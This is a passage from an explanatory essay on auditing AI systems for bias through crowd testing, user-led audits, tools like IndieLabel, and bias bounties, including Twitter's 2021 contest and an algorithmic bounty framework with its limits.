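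Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 10% from another. A tester who checks ten applications from each has about a 38% chance of seeing no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction. She would need about 200 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. She would also need to know which refusals were wrong, and therefore which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

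An organiser can overcome part of this problem by combining many people's tests. *STAR* could compare results across thousands of conversations because its program assigned the target groups at random. It found that the chatbot was more likely to repeat stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which no single tester could have established. But the program assigned only groups based on race and gender, so *STAR* couldn't test for a similar pattern by religion or disability.

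### Audits by ordinary users

Users also investigate systems without being invited. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collected 15 cases of ordinary users investigating algorithms they thought were harmful, in areas such as credit scoring, machine translation and online ratings. Experts can miss such harms because they lack the relevant cultural knowledge or don't anticipate how people will use the system, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022).

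Users have blind spots too. According to *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024), DeVos and others found that people's experiences determined which biases they recognised, and that they often relied on second-hand knowledge and had biases of their own. Comparing notes with other users helped them make sense of what they found.

*End-User Audits* describes IndieLabel, a tool that helps one person test a system on a large scale, using the example of software that scores online comments for toxicity. The user rates a small number of comments, and IndieLabel predicts how they would rate thousands more from similar patterns in the ratings that many other people gave when the software was trained. It then shows the user which subjects they and the software disagree about most, along with likely errors, and helps them write a report.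 According to Stanford HAI, the aim was to help people without technical training make broad claims that could convince a system's developers to act.

Seventeen people without technical backgrounds tried the tool. They found faults that formal audits had already identified and some that had received little attention, such as the software's failure to flag veiled hatred. This fits with *STAR*, in which members of a group were quicker to object to indirect allusions.

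IndieLabel avoids the problem of single outputs, but it relies on predictions of what the user thinks. These predictions are likely to be least accurate for someone whose views differ from those of everyone who rated the original comments. IndieLabel also doesn't show what causes the disagreements it finds.

More recent projects adapt such tools to particular communities. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with educators in Hawai‘i to design auditing tools, and observes that earlier research paid less attention to the harms specific communities experience. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects people's everyday conversations with language models and records what they were trying to do and whether they thought it worked. These records could reveal bad advice that people trying to attack a chatbot would never ask for. *STAR* was limited to English and to residents of the United States, and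 noted in 2024 that most red-teaming was in English.

### Twitter's bounty and its successors

Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. A *bias bounty* similarly offers money for finding unfair behaviour in an AI system. Twitter held the first known bias bounty in 2021, after users complained of racial bias in the tool that cropped photos for previews. The tool predicted which point in a photo would draw the eye and cropped around it. By the time of the contest, Twitter had published its own analysis and partly withdrawn the tool.

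Participants had a week to find further harms, using the model and its code. Four judges scored the entries, giving more points to harms that were severe, likely or widespread (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025, *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*). The organisers reported entries about many kinds of bias besides racial and gender bias, some from people with no background in machine learning.

Critics from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that rewarding the number of people affected discourages the search for harms to small groups, such as trans people. The scoring rules can therefore leave out some people's interests, just as the system being tested does. AlgorithmWatch, another advocacy group, complained that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm but not the ones that chose posts and targeted adverts.

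Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024 and found five bias bounty programmes, all run by American organisations. Four were open to the public, but the winners mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won first prize in a US Department of Defense contest that required no coding. He found that a language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Skilled outsiders can evidently find some harms to groups they weren't recruited to represent. These results don't show how many other harms they missed, or whether less technical participants would have found different ones.

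### Paying for a better model

Judging written entries takes time, and knowing about a fault doesn't repair it. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose a contest that a computer can judge and that updates the model automatically. A participant submits two things: a rule that defines a group, and a model that predicts better for that group. The system checks the claim on held-back cases by calculating

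gain = *μ* × Δ

where *μ* is the group's share of all cases and Δ is how much the new model reduces the group's average error. If the gain is large enough, the system uses the new model for that group and keeps the old one for everyone else.

If a group makes up 10% of applicants and a new model cuts the group's error from 30% to 20%, overall error falls by 0.1 × 0.1, or one percentage point. If the original model was wrong 28% of the time and every accepted update must reduce overall error by at least one point, the system can accept at most 28 updates. Total payments therefore have a known limit if they are proportional to the gains. The full method also checks whether an update for one group makes predictions worse for an earlier group and, if so, restores a better model for the earlier group.

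In a trial with 83 students and census data, one of the most successful teams made 15 updates and cut the model's error from 28.0% to 16.7%. All but 0.3 percentage points of the improvement came from using separate models for men and women, which probably reflects a weak starting model more than any deep difference between the sexes. In an informal comparison, teams that combined their own exploration with automated search did better than those that relied on automation alone. The researchers hadn't chosen the students for having been harmed by such predictions.

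The method can't correct for an omitted input. In the earlier example of file length and rent, the score for applicants with short files is already right on average, so no model limited to the same data can do better. Ruth can't submit "people with short files who pay their rent on time" as a group, because the data don't show who pays on time.

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but suggest that the contest could still provide a clue. If many participants try and fail to reduce a group's high error, the organisers may need to collect better data about that group, or the group's outcomes may just be hard to predict. The algorithm can't show which explanation is right or what fact is missing. Someone in the group might know, so a lender could ask applicants with short files what its data leave out.

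A biased label is a bigger problem, because the contest can then reward changes that make predictions worse. In the earlier collections example, the model that ignores neighbourhood predicts a risk of 11.5% for people with clean files in the second neighbourhood, where the true risk is 18.5%. Only 8.3% of these people will have a debt sent to collections, so a participant could submit 8.3% as a better prediction for them. The held-back cases have the same faulty label, so the change would score as an improvement, and the lender might pay for a prediction that is further from the truth.

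The formula also puts small groups at a disadvantage. If an update must raise accuracy by at least 0.2 percentage points, an update that helps only a group making up 0.1% of applicants can never qualify, even if the current model is wrong about everyone in the group and the update corrects every error.

### Scope, burden and follow-up

Some of the sharpest criticism of bounties comes from people they are supposed to help. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes two three-hour workshops at a 2022 research conference, one online and one in person. Several of the organizers had entered Twitter's contest and were disappointed that its scoring missed common harms to queer people. At the workshops, nine teams discussed how AI systems harm queer people and how to redesign bounties. All the participants were attending the conference, so they knew more about AI than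 most people do.

One team observed that lenders may treat life-saving surgery, such as gender transition, as elective, which makes it harder to borrow for than a car. Lenders have a financial reason for this, since they can repossess a car. The team identified an omitted value, the loan's importance to the borrower, without testing any system. A bounty that pays only for inaccurate predictions would not reward this observation.

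The teams also objected that companies decide what participants may question. One pointed out that the right response to a harmful system is often to stop using it, which bounties don't usually let people propose. Companies can justify limiting a particular test because a narrow task is easier to finish and judge, and *STAR*'s detailed instructions produced comparable results for each group. But this doesn't justify denying testers any other way to object.

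Six of the nine teams raised risks to the people taking part. Reporting a harm can reveal that someone is queer, and searching for harms means reading more abuse. One team asked, "Are bug bounties exploitative?" Bounties also leave much of the work unpaid, and about 25 participants in Twitter's contest received nothing. *STAR* paid everyone at least a local living wage for their time and let them take breaks or opt out. Its 8,360 conversations took 3,236 hours of testing and rating, or about 23 minutes per conversation.

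Abuse is unpleasant to read even for people who are paid to read it. *STAR*'s results suggest that affected people could do less of the work if others provoked the failures and members of the group judged the outputs. That would lose whatever members know about which situations to try, an advantage that *STAR* hardly tested.

People may do this work and see nothing change. Bounty participants usually can't make a company act on their findings, and Kucenko and colleagues found that Twitter was still the only company to have run a bias bounty on its own AI tool. Other companies may fear bad publicity or having to rebuild a product. Still, *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) mentions user audits that led large technology companies to change or abandon algorithms. Twitter, for example, changed its cropping tool after users complained, although the people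 who first complained received no credit or reward from the later bounty.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties can't work unless the affected communities own them, and some participants wanted communities to be able to veto a system entirely. Kucenko and colleagues favour designing bounties jointly with users, but recognise that companies may see even this as an extra burden and hold fewer bounties. A community that ran its own bounty could decide which harms count and how much to reward people for finding each one. But to test a lender's model, it would still need the lender's permission or a law requiring access.
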